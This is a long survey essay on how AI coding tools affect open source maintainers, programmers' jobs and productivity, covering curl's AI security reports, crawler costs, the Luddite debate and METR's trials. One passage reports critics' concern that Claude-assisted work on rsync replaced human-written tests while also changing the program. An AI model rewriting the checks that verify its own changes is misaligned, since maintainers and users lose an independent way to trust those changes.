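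In November another Anthropic service reported 45 vulnerabilities to curl at once. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not problems at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the flaw it reported. Stenberg found the reports good but observed that AI tends to find bugs no user has ever run into, and he may leave the programme if the findings stay this trivial. By then curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. Its users are safer as a result, but its maintainers have had far more work, most of it from reports that were worth reading.

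### Crawlers and disk drives

Language models also cost projects money even if those projects never receive a generated patch. Anyone can download a whole project from Codeberg with one command, but AI companies' crawlers request every page, including each version of every file and every way of sorting a list of bugs. Many of these requests trigger demanding database searches, which slow the site for everyone. Codeberg's volunteers have had to build defences that sometimes block legitimate users.

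In 2024, a single crawler downloaded 73 terabytes in a month from the documentation host Read the Docs, costing it more than $5,000. Companies could prevent most of this expense by downloading each project once and respecting the limits that hosts set, so it comes more from careless crawling than from language models themselves.

Codeberg owns its servers, and a type of drive it bought for €700 a few years ago now costs €3,700, an increase it blames on demand from AI. Some programmers working alone with a model also test and publish their software as if they had a large team and many users. Codeberg says a few of these projects use at least as much of its donated capacity as its largest communities do. A limit on storage and testing would address this directly, whoever wrote the code.

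### How newcomers become maintainers

The anthropologist Jean Lave and the computer scientist Etienne Wenger argued in *Situated Learning* (1991) that people learn a craft by joining those who practise it. Apprentices start with small, useful jobs and gradually take on more important ones. Free software projects work much like this, and many label easy bugs for beginners.

Yulin Fang and Derrick Neufeld tested the idea in 2009 on the developers of phpMyAdmin, a tool for managing databases. People's circumstances when they joined poorly predicted who would stay. Those who stayed had kept learning by improving the code and advising others. If that holds elsewhere, a beginner's first patch matters less than the discussion that follows, and someone who has a model answer the reviewer's questions misses much of the benefit.

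An experiment that Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published at Anthropic in 2026 supports part of this worry. They asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them, and let half use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50 per cent and the others averaged 67. Within the assisted group, people who had asked for explanations did much better than those who had mainly let the assistant write the code. The experiment covered one short session, so it is weak evidence about who becomes a maintainer years later. It does suggest that whether models help people learn, as Raphaël Hertzog hopes, depends heavily on how people use them.

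Models can also take easy jobs away from beginners. In February 2026, the developers of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, turned down an autonomous agent's patch for a bug. They could have fixed the bug quickly themselves but had set it aside for human beginners to learn from.

Volunteer projects still attract first-time contributors. In a curl release from the second half of 2026, 29 of the 43 people who wrote code were new to the project. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many will still be there in two years. Language models make a first patch easier to write, so a project could attract more newcomers and still end up with fewer future maintainers.

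### Allbery's motivation crisis

Beginners also need somebody willing to teach them. On 31 July 2026 Russ Allbery, a longtime Debian developer, wrote to a security mailing list that open source faced "a motivation crisis that has been building for a long time". Allbery (2026) argues in *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* that most projects are hobbies, and that people keep up a hobby largely because they enjoy it. Floods of AI-assisted security reports make it less enjoyable, adding to older annoyances such as demanding users. Because the reports may be right, maintainers feel guilty about neglecting them, and that guilt leads to burnout.

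Someone told Allbery that he had a moral obligation to review newcomers' code. He refused because he hates reviewing code more than any other part of programming, and the time would have come from his volunteer hours, where "that tank is empty". Such reluctance is a problem for anyone who wants to answer the flood of patches with more mentoring, though Allbery says it predates language models.

Paying maintainers is the usual answer, and large projects often do it, but many people who maintain small projects already have full-time jobs and no time for more paid work. In a follow-up on 2 August, Allbery described a "vast chasm" between volunteering and a stable salary, which occasional donations can't bridge. He also expects some of the current funding to disappear when investors lose interest in AI.

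Stenberg's experience supports Allbery on both points. He has worked on curl full time since 2019, and in 2026 the flood of reports made his wife worry about his hours for the first time. The project then refused vulnerability reports throughout July, except from paying customers. Stenberg writes that within days the maintainers felt relieved and went back to reviewing features they liked, and that it felt like "the good old days again". No company bought a support contract to keep its access during the break. Curl's users apparently either value the work less than the maintainers do or trust them to return.

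### Vouching and other defences

One response is to vet contributors before reviewing their code. In February 2026 Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, released Vouch, a tool for doing this. A project that uses it keeps a list of trusted contributors and can automatically close pull requests from anyone else. Newcomers introduce themselves and explain what they want to do, and a maintainer who is satisfied adds them to the list. Projects can also rely on one another's lists.

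Vouching reduces the burden on reviewers, because reading an introduction takes a minute and reviewing a patch may take an hour. It also restores some of the information that a polished patch no longer gives. But a model can write a good introduction too, and shy or unconnected beginners may not bother to write one. Vouching will not stop a patient attacker either. Someone calling himself Jia Tan spent more than two years earning the trust of the maintainer of xz, a compression tool, before planting a backdoor that a Microsoft engineer discovered in 2024.

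Other projects restrict what people may submit. PyTorch, a machine learning library, requires every pull request to address a bug or request already on its list. Kornia, a computer vision library, asks contributors to paste in the results of tests they ran themselves. The developers of JabRef, a reference manager, use a file to instruct coding agents not to write entire pull requests, which works only if the agents read and follow it. Requiring agreement before a large change is probably the most useful of these rules. It would have let Node.js's developers decide whether they wanted a virtual file system before anyone had to read 19,000 lines of code. Wu and Cheung report that the developers discussed such a rule in April.

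Developers at the same meeting considered letting people outside the core group review more code to build up trust. This could shorten the review queue and also produce more maintainers, since beginners would practise judging code, the skill that is now scarce. Experienced developers would still have to check the beginners' reviews at first.

Models can do some of the reviewing. Stenberg finds that after people have checked a complicated change, an AI reviewer often finds another problem or two. He says such tools are "simply not good enough" to replace human reviewers, who also make sure that a change fits the project's design. If the tools improve, reviewing could take much less effort, which would narrow the gap between the work of submitting a change and the work of reviewing it. Maintainers would then have to decide how much of their own code they still want to understand.

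Money helps a project most when someone has time to do the paid work. According to the Atlantic Council, the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from AI and technology companies in March 2026 to help maintainers deal with security reports. That would pay 125 developers $100,000 each for one year. ISRG, the non-profit behind the free certificate service Let's Encrypt, expects AI to remove a large share of the flaws in software such as Firefox. It does not expect the same for the vast majority of projects, which lack the means or motivation to use AI, and attackers can scan those projects too.

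### What to measure

Pull requests and vulnerability reports are easy to count, but models can push both numbers up whether or not a project benefits. Four other measurements would tell us more:

- Maintainers' hours for each change they merge, including the time they spend on changes they reject. If this rises, contributors are saving time at the maintainers' expense.
- The share of first-time contributors who are still active after two years, and the share who review other people's work. Comparing people who joined in 2022 with those who joined in 2026 would show whether projects are losing future maintainers.
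- The time from a valid security report to a released fix, and the number of known flaws waiting. Users could end up less safe if discovery outpaces repair.
- The number of small projects whose only maintainer quits or stops responding.

Comparing projects that ban AI with projects that allow it would be misleading, because a project may adopt a ban when it is already overwhelmed. A fairer test would be to take similar projects that all want to try vouching, randomly choose which start first, and compare them over the following six months. GitHub and Codeberg already hold most of the data on contributors and waiting times, but maintainers would have to record their own hours, and whoever runs the study should pay them for doing so.

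## Whether programmers may object to being automated

Many of the volunteers who object to language models also write software for a living. Their critics point out that programmers have spent decades automating other people's jobs. These critics often call the objectors luddites, though they don't all mean the same thing by the word.

### Four meanings of "luddite"

Some engineers use "luddite" to mean someone who can't judge the tools. Marc Tarpenning, a co-founder of Tesla, sees a trend in software of "luddism stemming from a misunderstanding of the situation", and gives the fear of AI as the clearest example. In *Luddism 2026*, the programmer Alain Di Chiappari answers readers who attacked his claim that coding agents can replace many ready-made software frameworks. He thinks many of them are scared and in denial, and he compares people whose speed hasn't changed with AI to someone using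 a forge to heat coffee. Programmers who still say that models can't write working code are wrong, but many critics don't claim that.

In everyday use, as NPR explains, "luddite" is an insult for people who dislike new technology in general. The Hacker News commenter who complained of a "'progressive' luddite mentality" among hackers seems to have meant something like this, which is an odd charge to bring against people who program for pleasure.

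"Luddite" can also be a harsher accusation, that programmers are protecting a privileged trade. *The loom-maker's luddism*, an essay on neonvagabond.xyz, says the whole argument is about "some people wanting to keep their high salaries and cushy jobs".

Other programmers call themselves Luddites because they object to who benefits from AI and who decides how to use it. The German critic Jürgen Geuter, who writes as tante, gave a talk in January 2026 called "The Luddites were right" (Geuter, *Die Ludditen hatten recht*). Brian Merchant, whose *Blood in the Machine* helped spread this meaning of the word, accepts that AI can produce decent code. In a conversation with Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, he asked whether companies still save money after paying people to check it. Willison (2023) had avoided comparing anyone to the Luddites because he considered it a "cheap shot", until an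 article persuaded him that the comparison was more relevant and sympathetic than he had thought.

Some people who refuse to use the models fit none of these descriptions. The programmer purplesyringa avoids them for the sake of reliability, an engineering reason unrelated to jobs or politics. Purplesyringa writes in *Don't call yourself an artisanal programmer* (2026) that tests and AI reviews can show that code is 99 per cent right, but only someone who has designed it slowly from the ground up can get the rest right. This argument puts a lot of faith in careful people, even though careful people wrote the flaw that remained in curl for 25 years.

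### Goedecke's argument

Programmers who admire the Luddites have chosen the wrong ancestors, according to Goedecke (2026), in *Software engineers don't get to be Luddites about AI*. His argument, published on 12 October, goes like this:

1. Commercial software is valuable because it does work that somebody would otherwise pay a person to do. His examples include typing pools, travel agencies, typesetting companies and the runners on trading floors. He makes an exception for games and social networks.
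2. Programmers have worked for automation and profited from it, whatever they say they believe. Open source contributors helped too, since every change they made added a part to the same machine.
3. Programmers therefore resemble the smiths and mechanics who built the power looms. They don't resemble the textile workers whom the looms replaced.
4. People who went along with automation while it took other people's jobs can't fairly turn against it when it reaches their own. He calls doing so "undignified".

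Goedecke leans towards thinking the industrial revolution was good, but he doesn't claim that automation always is. He accepts that people can have other reasons to dislike AI. After readers commented, he added that anyone who has not personally profited from automation is "blameless", and he agreed with one reader that some software does things no human could have done.

The same reader had pointed out that AI also threatens many people who aren't engineers. Goedecke replied that engineering managers have profited from automation too. That reply covers managers but not illustrators and translators, who never automated anyone's job. A programmer can object on their behalf.

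### The lockout of 1852

Goedecke supports his third step with a historical example. By the middle of the nineteenth century, better machine tools allowed boys and labourers to do the work of well-paid mechanics. The mechanics called these newcomers "illegal men" because they had not served an apprenticeship. Goedecke writes that the mechanics' protest failed after four months, when their money ran out, and that it failed partly because people rightly saw them as hypocrites.

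*Trade Union Policy and the 1852 Lock-Out in the British Engineering Industry*, by the historian Keith Burgess, confirms the part about machines. Once a skilled man had set up a self-acting tool, a labourer could often mind it, and sometimes several at once. The manufacturer James Nasmyth moved one labourer from a single machine at 16 shillings a week to six machines at 21 shillings. In April 1851 the skilled men at Hibbert and Platt, a large machine maker in Oldham, demanded that the firm abolish piecework and regular overtime and take the labourers off the machines. The trade's newspaper insisted, "We are not enemies to progress in any shape," but feared that the machines would eventually leave the mechanic almost nothing to do. The firm gave way in May and promised to make the change by Christmas.

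The national union, the Amalgamated Society of Engineers, never adopted the demand about labourers, which its leaders called a local matter. They campaigned only against piecework and regular overtime. When members refused overtime from 1 January 1852, many of the larger employers in London and Lancashire locked out their workers. The employers told the public that the union wanted the labourers dismissed, and *The Times* believed them. Historians have argued ever since about which grievance mattered most. *The Origins of the 1852 Lock-Out in the British Engineering Industry Reconsidered* (1978), which Goedecke cites, opens by calling the dispute "a bone of contention".

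Burgess attributes the union's defeat to money and replacement workers, and doesn't mention hypocrisy. The lockout put as many as 3,500 union members out of work, along with 1,500 other skilled men and 10,000 unapprenticed workers. To win, the union would have had to support them all. In six months it spent more than £63,000 and took in about £44,000, including only about £4,000 from the public. Nasmyth meanwhile promoted labourers to fill the vacancies and bought more self-acting machines. Public opinion did favour the employers, but Burgess says this was mainly because people believed owners could do as they liked with their own property. Even when *The Times* likened the engineers' complaint to "the cry of the handloom weavers", in a line Goedecke quotes, it was accusing them of fighting the inevitable, not of hypocrisy.

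Goedecke also overstates the mechanics' fate when he writes that they were "automated away". Their union grew from about 11,000 members in 1852 to more than 70,000 by the early 1890s. The dispute does contain a warning for programmers, but a different one from his. The engineers had kept unapprenticed men out of their union, and then could not win without them. Developers who want to keep out people who learned to program with a model could end up just as isolated.

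### Replies about art, power and training

In *Programming Isn't Special*, published three days before Goedecke's essay, the Python developer Glyph Lefkowitz (2026) urged programmers to reject AI as artists have. Goedecke links to it as an example of the anger he has in mind, and mocks the idea that programming is a priceless art. But Lefkowitz thinks programmers are making an exception of their own field by accepting AI in it on the grounds that code is merely functional, and he doesn't ask for special treatment.

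Lefkowitz replies that most art is functional too. He cites the critic John Berger's account of an art historian who wrote ecstatically about a group portrait that a poor old painter had made because he needed the work. Novelists and advertising copywriters use many of the same skills, and Lefkowitz thinks most code is like copywriting, which is ordinary work that still takes some creativity.

Lefkowitz's best evidence is his own invention, Deferred, an object that stands in for a result that hasn't arrived yet. Programmers used to pass two extra functions with every request, one for success and one for failure, which he found ugly. Deferred influenced later tools, including the "promises" that JavaScript programmers now use. He says he would have had neither the skill nor the motivation to create it if he hadn't first endured the tedium of the old way. If agents take over the tedious work,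 fewer people may notice what needs a better design. This is a guess, since people can also use agents to try designs they would never have had time to build.

Graham Lee (2026), in *Reasons to dislike AI coding*, had already given the obvious answer to the argument from art, which is that people who want software are usually paying for an outcome, and the outcome is the same however the program was made. This is true of a finished program but less convincing for something like Deferred, whose value lay largely in what other programmers learned from it. Goedecke's charge still partly applies to Lefkowitz, however. Programmers automated typesetting, which had at least as good a claim to be art as programming does, so to be consistent he would have to regret that loss as well.

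Geuter gave his talk at an event in Bremen about how AI shifts power at work. He is hard to dismiss as a technophobe, because he is the research director of a Berlin studio that builds interactive installations, where his job is to find interesting uses for new technology. If the dispute is about power, it matters less who built the machines. The mill owner set the weavers' wages and decided how many of them to keep, not the mechanic who made the power looms. A programmer can believe that employers should have to negotiate with typists and programmers alike before bringing in new machinery. This is the strongest reply to Goedecke's third step, although few well-paid programmers campaigned for the typists.

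Dave Thomas, co-author of the handbook *The Pragmatic Programmer*, had made a milder case for the Luddites some months earlier (pragdave, *Be a Luddite*). He writes that they opposed the way employers introduced technology, not technology itself, and that they wanted training and apprenticeships. He mainly addresses companies, warning them that dismissing junior developers is "eating your seed corn", because senior developers are junior ones who have learned from experience, and the companies will later have to hire senior developers at a high price. He wants companies to train their staff to use AI, and tells developers who have sworn never to touch it to think again.

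Thomas's advice is sensible, but the Luddites are an odd model for it. They did want employers to respect apprenticeship, largely because it limited who could enter the trade, but the Yorkshire croppers were not asking to be trained on the shearing frame. The failed proposals to introduce the machines gradually would have supported his advice better.

### Past conduct and present claims

Even if programmers profited when other people lost their jobs, they could still be right about AI, just as a smoker can be right that smoking causes cancer. If a programmer predicts that AI will leave many people without work while a few companies keep the gains, whether that happens doesn't depend on who predicted it. The programmer's past is a good reason to suspect bias, but the prediction still has to be judged on the evidence.

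Goedecke writes that engineers who think it wrong to destroy jobs ought to destroy their own too, which is more than fairness requires. Doing so would not help the travel agents who lost work to software. An engineer who now regrets how they were treated could support severance pay, retraining or a basic income for everyone who loses a job this way. Programmers who demand protection that they never wanted for anyone else are inconsistent, as Goedecke says, but they can correct that by demanding it for everyone.

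### The charge of protecting a trade

*The loom-maker's luddism* reaches much the same conclusion as Goedecke, but draws on Marx. Its author, a programmer with more than ten years' experience, could not find a software job and packs meat at a grocery store. The author does not object to developers who openly resist AI out of self-interest, only to those who present the defence of one well-paid trade as a moral struggle on behalf of everybody. In the author's view, they are in effect asking for software to cost more and for programming to take longer to learn, which keeps other people out.

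The essay compares this with making cloth by machine. By its estimate, a medieval shirt took 579 hours of spinning, weaving and sewing, while a worker today can sew a T-shirt in six to twelve minutes. The author argues that everyone else would have been poorer if the Luddites had won. The author also thinks the Luddites were bound to lose, because even in an economy of worker cooperatives, those that used the machines would have outcompeted those that didn't.

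For decades, programmers have also been reducing the skill their own trade requires. High-level languages spared them from learning the hardware, and open source meant a company no longer had to write everything itself. Hardly anyone complained. The author asks, "Why was it okay to automate the filing clerk, but not the junior developer?"

The history here is rough, since the comparison of shirts skips from the Middle Ages to the present, and the Nottinghamshire knitters did not want to end the use of stocking frames, which they worked on themselves. Still, cheaper cloth greatly benefited people who had owned very little of it. Developers who complain that AI will let too many people program can also fairly be accused of protectionism. Hackers have especially weak grounds for this complaint, because the first tenet of Levy's hacker ethic was that access to computers should be unlimited.

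The charge fits Codeberg's case for refusal much less well. Its volunteers host other people's free software, and keeping generated projects off their servers will hardly raise a programmer's salary. Zig's maintainers want more people who understand the compiler, and they spend their own time training them. As for paid developers, unions have always bargained in their members' interest, and the public sometimes benefits too. The author would rather see developers form cooperatives and use open models than try to hold the technology back. Hong Minhee wants something similar.

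### Free software as Luddism

Goedecke counts open source among the forces of automation. Gavin Mueller argues nearly the opposite in *Breaking Things at Work*, calling free software a Luddite technology, meaning one that people create to keep control over their own work. In Mueller's view, Stallman built something, copyleft, that damaged the business model of companies selling closed programs, much as Luddite knitters damaged knitting frames.

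Mueller finds the same spirit in later tools. Tor hides who is visiting a website. RequestPolicy, a browser extension, blocked the hidden connections that advertisers use to follow people from site to site, which also made many commercial pages unusable. Hackers who use such tools are skilled with computers and enthusiastic about them, but they resist what companies want to do to them with computers.

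This describes Stallman well, since he started GNU to restore a way of working that he had lost. The cypherpunks also fit.

The "Luddite" label describes other hackers badly. The Luddites wanted to limit who could do their work, while a free software licence lets anyone do it. Freedom 0 covers an employer who uses the program to replace its staff. The hackers at MIT happily automated tasks that bored them, as Bob Wagner did with his homework. The organisers of the open source campaign courted the executives whom Mueller wants workers to resist. Companies then built much of their automation on free software and eventually trained language models on it.

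Mueller is right about one tradition within hacker culture, which weakens the second step of Goedecke's argument. Some programmers objected to companies' control of software for decades before AI threatened their jobs, and gave up convenience and sometimes money to do so. But they seldom objected to automation. Someone who follows Stallman can consistently refuse a closed model that writes code, but needs a different argument to refuse one released as free software.

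### What has happened to developers' jobs

Whether programmers are losing work because of AI, and how much skill the remaining work needs, are factual questions. Employment figures cannot determine what society owes people who lose their work or who should share the gains, because those are questions of fairness.

In *Looms & Agents*, the engineer Abbott Gribben argues that the comparison between programmers and weavers fails on skill. A power loom let an employer hire people with little training, whereas somebody directing a coding agent still has to judge whether a design makes sense. Cloth also needs little attention once sold, while teams of engineers work full time to keep software running. Agents now do more of that repair work than they did in the studies from 2024 and 2025 he relies on. Gribben expected this, and answers that somebody will still have to understand a system when it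 breaks. He is probably right, but he admits that nobody knows how many such people employers will need.

In *coders after ai* (2026), Anil Dash expects the worst losses among people who took up programming as a stable job and don't consider it part of who they are. Early evidence suggests that age matters too. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University examined records from ADP, a large American payroll company. By July 2025 the number of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20 per cent from its peak in late 2022, with no such fall among older developers. Employment of young workers had also fallen in other jobs that AI can partly do, such as customer service, even compared with other workers at the same companies.

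AI may not be the whole cause of the job cuts. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022, before chatbots could do much programming. Abbott Gribben suspects that some employers blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) studied about 25,000 workers in eleven occupations, including software development, and found that chatbots had made almost no difference to pay or hours by the end of 2024.

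Both studies use data from before coding agents became much more useful in November 2025, so they can't show how agents affected employment in 2026. Payroll records for 2026 would be a better test, especially if researchers could compare employers that use agents heavily with those that don't.

Even a clear loss of programming jobs might not mean less work overall, because cheaper software could lead people to order more of it. Goedecke mentions that the engineer behind VisiCalc, an early spreadsheet, agonised over whether it would put bookkeepers out of work. NPR's *Planet Money* reported in 2015 that the United States had lost about 400,000 jobs for bookkeeping and accounting clerks since 1980 and gained about 600,000 for accountants. The clerks who lost their jobs did not necessarily become accountants.

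Goedecke's argument applies least to young developers, who have the most to complain about if they are still losing the most. Someone who left university in 2025 and can't find a first job has never profited from automating other people's work, so they are blameless under his own exception. His argument is strongest against senior engineers with long, well-paid careers, who had lost the least by the end of the Stanford data.

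## Pressure on engineers to use or refuse AI, and whether the tools deliver

Most senior engineers kept their jobs through 2025, but many could no longer decide whether to use AI. Employers began to require it, while some colleagues looked down on people who used it and others on people who didn't. Much of this pressure comes from beliefs about whether the tools work, and researchers have tested those beliefs several times.

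### From mandates to spending caps

In April 2025 Tobias Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told his staff in a memo that using AI was now "a baseline expectation". Performance reviews would cover AI use, and teams had to show why AI couldn't do the work before hiring anyone. Two months later Business Insider reported that Julia Liuson, who ran Microsoft's developer division, had told managers that using AI was "no longer optional". Meta announced that from 2026 it would judge employees partly on their "AI-driven impact".

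The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase fired engineers who had not signed up for AI coding tools. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said on a podcast in August 2025 that he had bought licences for two tools and been told it would take months to get half the engineers using them. He ordered all of them to sign up by the end of the week or attend a meeting on Saturday. A few who came had good reasons for not signing up, such as having just returned from a trip, and he fired the others. He admitted this was heavy-handed. The engineers lost their jobs for ignoring his instruction, not for writing code by hand, but their colleagues must have felt pressure to use the tools. Eric Vaughan, who runs the software company IgniteTech, told Fortune the same month that he had replaced nearly 80 per cent of his staff in 2023 and early 2024 because they resisted AI, and that technical staff had been the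 most resistant.

Some companies also ranked employees by how many tokens they used, and competing to use the most became known as "tokenmaxxing". Amazon employees reportedly had agents do meaningless tasks to climb an unofficial leaderboard, which the company closed in May 2026 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*). *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) cites a Fortune report on a similar ranking at Meta, where the top user averaged 281 billion tokens in 30 days, which could have cost the company more than $1.4 million.

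Companies soon reconsidered because of the bills. By June 2026, AT&T, Meta, Uber and Walmart were capping their employees' AI use, and the heaviest-spending firms were paying $7,500 per employee per month (Constantin 2026, *Tokenminimizing*). Microsoft set new limits in August (Moore 2026, *Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for*). Other large companies now send only their hardest requests to the most expensive models (The Information, *Cognition’s Plan to Limit Tokenmaxxing to the Most Efficient Engineers*). Lütke complained in September that some Shopify workers were throwing "slop grenades", generated emails and code that their colleagues had to sort out.

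Most of these changes were about money, but Amazon went further in October, when it revised its guidelines for software engineers. If AI doesn't help with an engineer's work, Amazon now calls that "a finding, not a failing" and asks the engineer to document why. It also calls counting tokens or lines of code a "deeply flawed" way to measure productivity. But Osmonbekov notes that Amazon has kept its usage figures, and it encourages managers to find out why their lightest users use AI so little. Engineers who have tried the tools and found them unhelpful are now fairly safe, but those who refuse to use them because of the climate or the companies' conduct have no such finding to report.

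### Being left behind

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that people would lose their jobs to somebody who uses AI rather than to AI itself. Programmers tell one another much the same thing. Andrej Karpathy, who coined "vibe coding", wrote in December 2025 that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer", which suggests that starting early is not enough to keep up with the tools.

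Colleagues can also apply pressure without saying anything. Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied which Microsoft engineers tried Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a text terminal, between January and April 2026. The odds of an engineer trying it in a given week were about three times as high when more than a quarter of their peers had used it as when none had done so recently. The odds were 82 per cent higher for engineers whose manager used it. The researchers acknowledge that some of this may reflect similar people working together.

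In the study, engineers who had used the older version of Copilot in their code editors were more likely to try the new agent, but their odds of sticking with it were 12 to 15 per cent lower than those of engineers who had not. The study didn't measure skill, so it can't rule out a lasting disadvantage for late starters, but it gives no reason to think that people who skip one generation of tools will be unable to take up the next. For engineers who refuse AI at a company like Coinbase, their boss's reaction is a bigger risk than falling behind.

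### The campaign against rsync

Programmers who use AI face pressure too. Andrew Tridgell co-created rsync, a file-copying tool that many people use for backups, and his work on BitKeeper led indirectly to Git. In 2026 he was retired but still maintaining rsync, and AI-generated security reports were arriving faster than he could handle them. In a blog post that OSnews quotes, he explained that rsync needed more thorough tests, automated checks on more kinds of computer and extra protection against attacks. He called this "a huge amount of work", said he would rather have been out sailing, and used Claude to help.

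After rsync 3.4.3 fixed several security flaws, some users found that their incremental backups, which copy only what has changed, had stopped working. They looked through the project's history and found changes made with Claude's help. *Please do not vibe f–- up this software* (Page, 2026) describes how a routine bug hunt then became a fight about AI. On a FreeBSD forum, in a thread called *RIP rsync*, one poster was still looking for confirmation of the backup error but was "alarmed enough that Claude is involved". Another wrote that it was worrying to see smart people "get psychosis".

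Some critics had better arguments. On Hacker News, mort96 pointed out that Claude had helped change rsync itself as well as its tests, and that Tridgell had used it to rewrite the tests in Python and deleted the old ones. Tests that people wrote before Claude was involved are a useful check on its changes, so replacing them while also changing the program is risky. Tridgell replied that he "did not just vibe-code" the conversion.

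GodelNumbering found a specific mistake in a change to rsync written with Claude. The change made rsync request zero-filled memory from the operating system every time it needed memory, which looks safer but takes longer than requesting memory without the zeros. This can slow down large jobs, and the project later reversed the change.

None of this shows that Claude broke the backups. In a Hacker News discussion that included RustyRussell and jorvi (2026), one commenter objected that Tridgell had put breaking changes into releases people relied on. Another replied that the breakage did not seem to come from Claude's part of the work, though they had not seen a full analysis. Security fixes often break unusual setups, and rsync has many options. Critics could have checked before blaming the model, because Git can test the versions between a working release and a broken one to find the change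 responsible. In the commentary *the rsync thing*, techstackups thought that people who had tried to maintain free software themselves were more sympathetic to Tridgell.

The row prompted Armin Ronacher to write *Communities of Not*, about groups that form around giving something up. He compares developers who are sceptical of language models with people who choose not to have children or cars. At their best, he writes, such groups stand for something, such as safer streets or the future of labour. But the thing they refuse can become the centre of their identity. When a cyclist they admire buys a Porsche, or a respected developer tries a language model, members feel betrayed, even though that person never joined the group. Ronacher admits he has behaved this way himself. He accepts that resisting AI can be legitimate, because developers encounter models in their work whether they want to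 or not, but he says this doesn't excuse acting as a mob.

He is right about the posts that analysed Tridgell instead of the bug. But his comparison with a cyclist who buys a Porsche leaves out the users' own stake. A faulty release of rsync might endanger their files, so they were entitled to ask how Tridgell was testing his changes. Enthusiasts can also make AI part of their identity. Thomas Ptacek, for example, called his sceptical friends "nuts" in the title of his essay.

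### Experiments on stigma

In August 2025, Oguz Acar and colleagues reported in *Harvard Business Review* on the stigma of using AI among engineers at a large technology company. They asked 1,026 engineers to evaluate the same piece of Python code and told some of them that its author had used AI. Those engineers rated the author's competence 9 per cent lower on average. The reduction was 13 per cent when they thought the author was a woman and 6 per cent when they thought it was a man. Engineers who did not use AI themselves judged most harshly. In a separate survey of 919 engineers, those who most feared being thought less competent used AI the least. They were more often women and older engineers.

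Some of that penalty is reasonable, because good code is weaker evidence of an author's ability if the author had help. Rust's maintainers no longer trust a polished patch for the same reason. But this can't explain why the penalty was twice as large for women as for men when the work was identical.

Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll of Duke University found a similar penalty in four experiments with more than 4,400 people, published in 2025. Participants expected colleagues to see them as lazier and less competent if they used AI, and other participants did judge AI users that way. In a simulated hiring task, however, managers who often used AI preferred candidates who also used it. The penalty also shrank when AI was clearly useful for the job. Whether admitting to AI use helps or hurts an engineer may therefore depend on the team.

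Engineers have a reason to hide their AI use, especially where their employer requires AI and their reviewers distrust it. This may partly explain why so many Linux contributors left off the "Assisted-by" tag. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported in 2025, from 13 experiments, that disclosing AI use lowers people's trust in someone, but being exposed by somebody else lowers it more. Contributors who expect nobody to find out therefore still have an incentive to keep quiet.

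### METR's two trials

For about a year, one very good experiment supported the sceptics. In early 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced developers to work on large open source projects they knew well. The developers chose 246 tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Most used Cursor, an AI code editor, with the Claude models of the time. The developers expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster, and afterwards believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster, but they took 19 per cent longer when they could use it (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent).

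People quickly shortened this to "AI slows down developers". METR (2025) suspected that the short version might not hold and considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a more reliable lesson.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. With AI, the returning developers took 18 per cent less time (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more) and the new developers took 4 per cent less (interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both results are consistent with no effect. A later analysis of the same data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), reports an average speedup of about 6 per cent for the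 whole group.

The true gain was probably larger than METR's trial measured. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some of the keenest users never joined. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. People who ran several agents at once found it hard to record how long each task took. Becker and colleagues concluded that AI had likely sped developers up by early 2026, but that their data were very weak evidence of how much.

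The developers' reluctance to work without AI shows that they valued it. But the first trial had already found that developers could like a tool that slowed them down, so their enthusiasm doesn't show that AI made them faster. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, technical workers estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. They put the figure at 1.3 times when looking back a year, to the period of the first trial. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey, perhaps because they remembered the trial.

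### More code, but not much more finished software

Studies of whole companies now provide better evidence. Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied Microsoft engineers who were using Claude Code or Copilot CLI in the second week of January 2026. They estimated how many pull requests these engineers would have merged without the tools, based on colleagues who never used either one. Over the next four months, the users merged 24 per cent more than estimated (interval about 15 to 34 per cent). All of Microsoft's engineers could already use AI in their code editors, so this is roughly the benefit of agents over older AI tools rather than over no AI.

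The gain at Microsoft did not fade during those four months. An earlier study by Hao He and colleagues found that open source projects that adopted Cursor had lost their extra output by the third month. But the people at Microsoft who adopted agents chose to do so, and may have differed from their colleagues in other ways. The researchers who studied them also point out that they work for a company that sells these tools.

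*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard, used records from 718 companies, covering about 700,000 workers up to March 2026, to compare companies that adopted AI earlier with those that adopted it later or not at all. Coding agents increased pull requests by 23 per cent, close to Microsoft's figure. But the number of tasks and projects that companies finished rose only slightly, too little to distinguish from zero, and Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase of more than 12 per cent. The tasks did not seem to get bigger either. Reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and more of the changes needed revision.

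Volunteer maintainers had described the same bottleneck, but critics could dismiss their accounts as complaints about careless strangers. In this study, however, the companies were paying both the people who wrote the code and those who reviewed it. The companies may get more from agents once they reorganise their reviewing, which few could have done by March.

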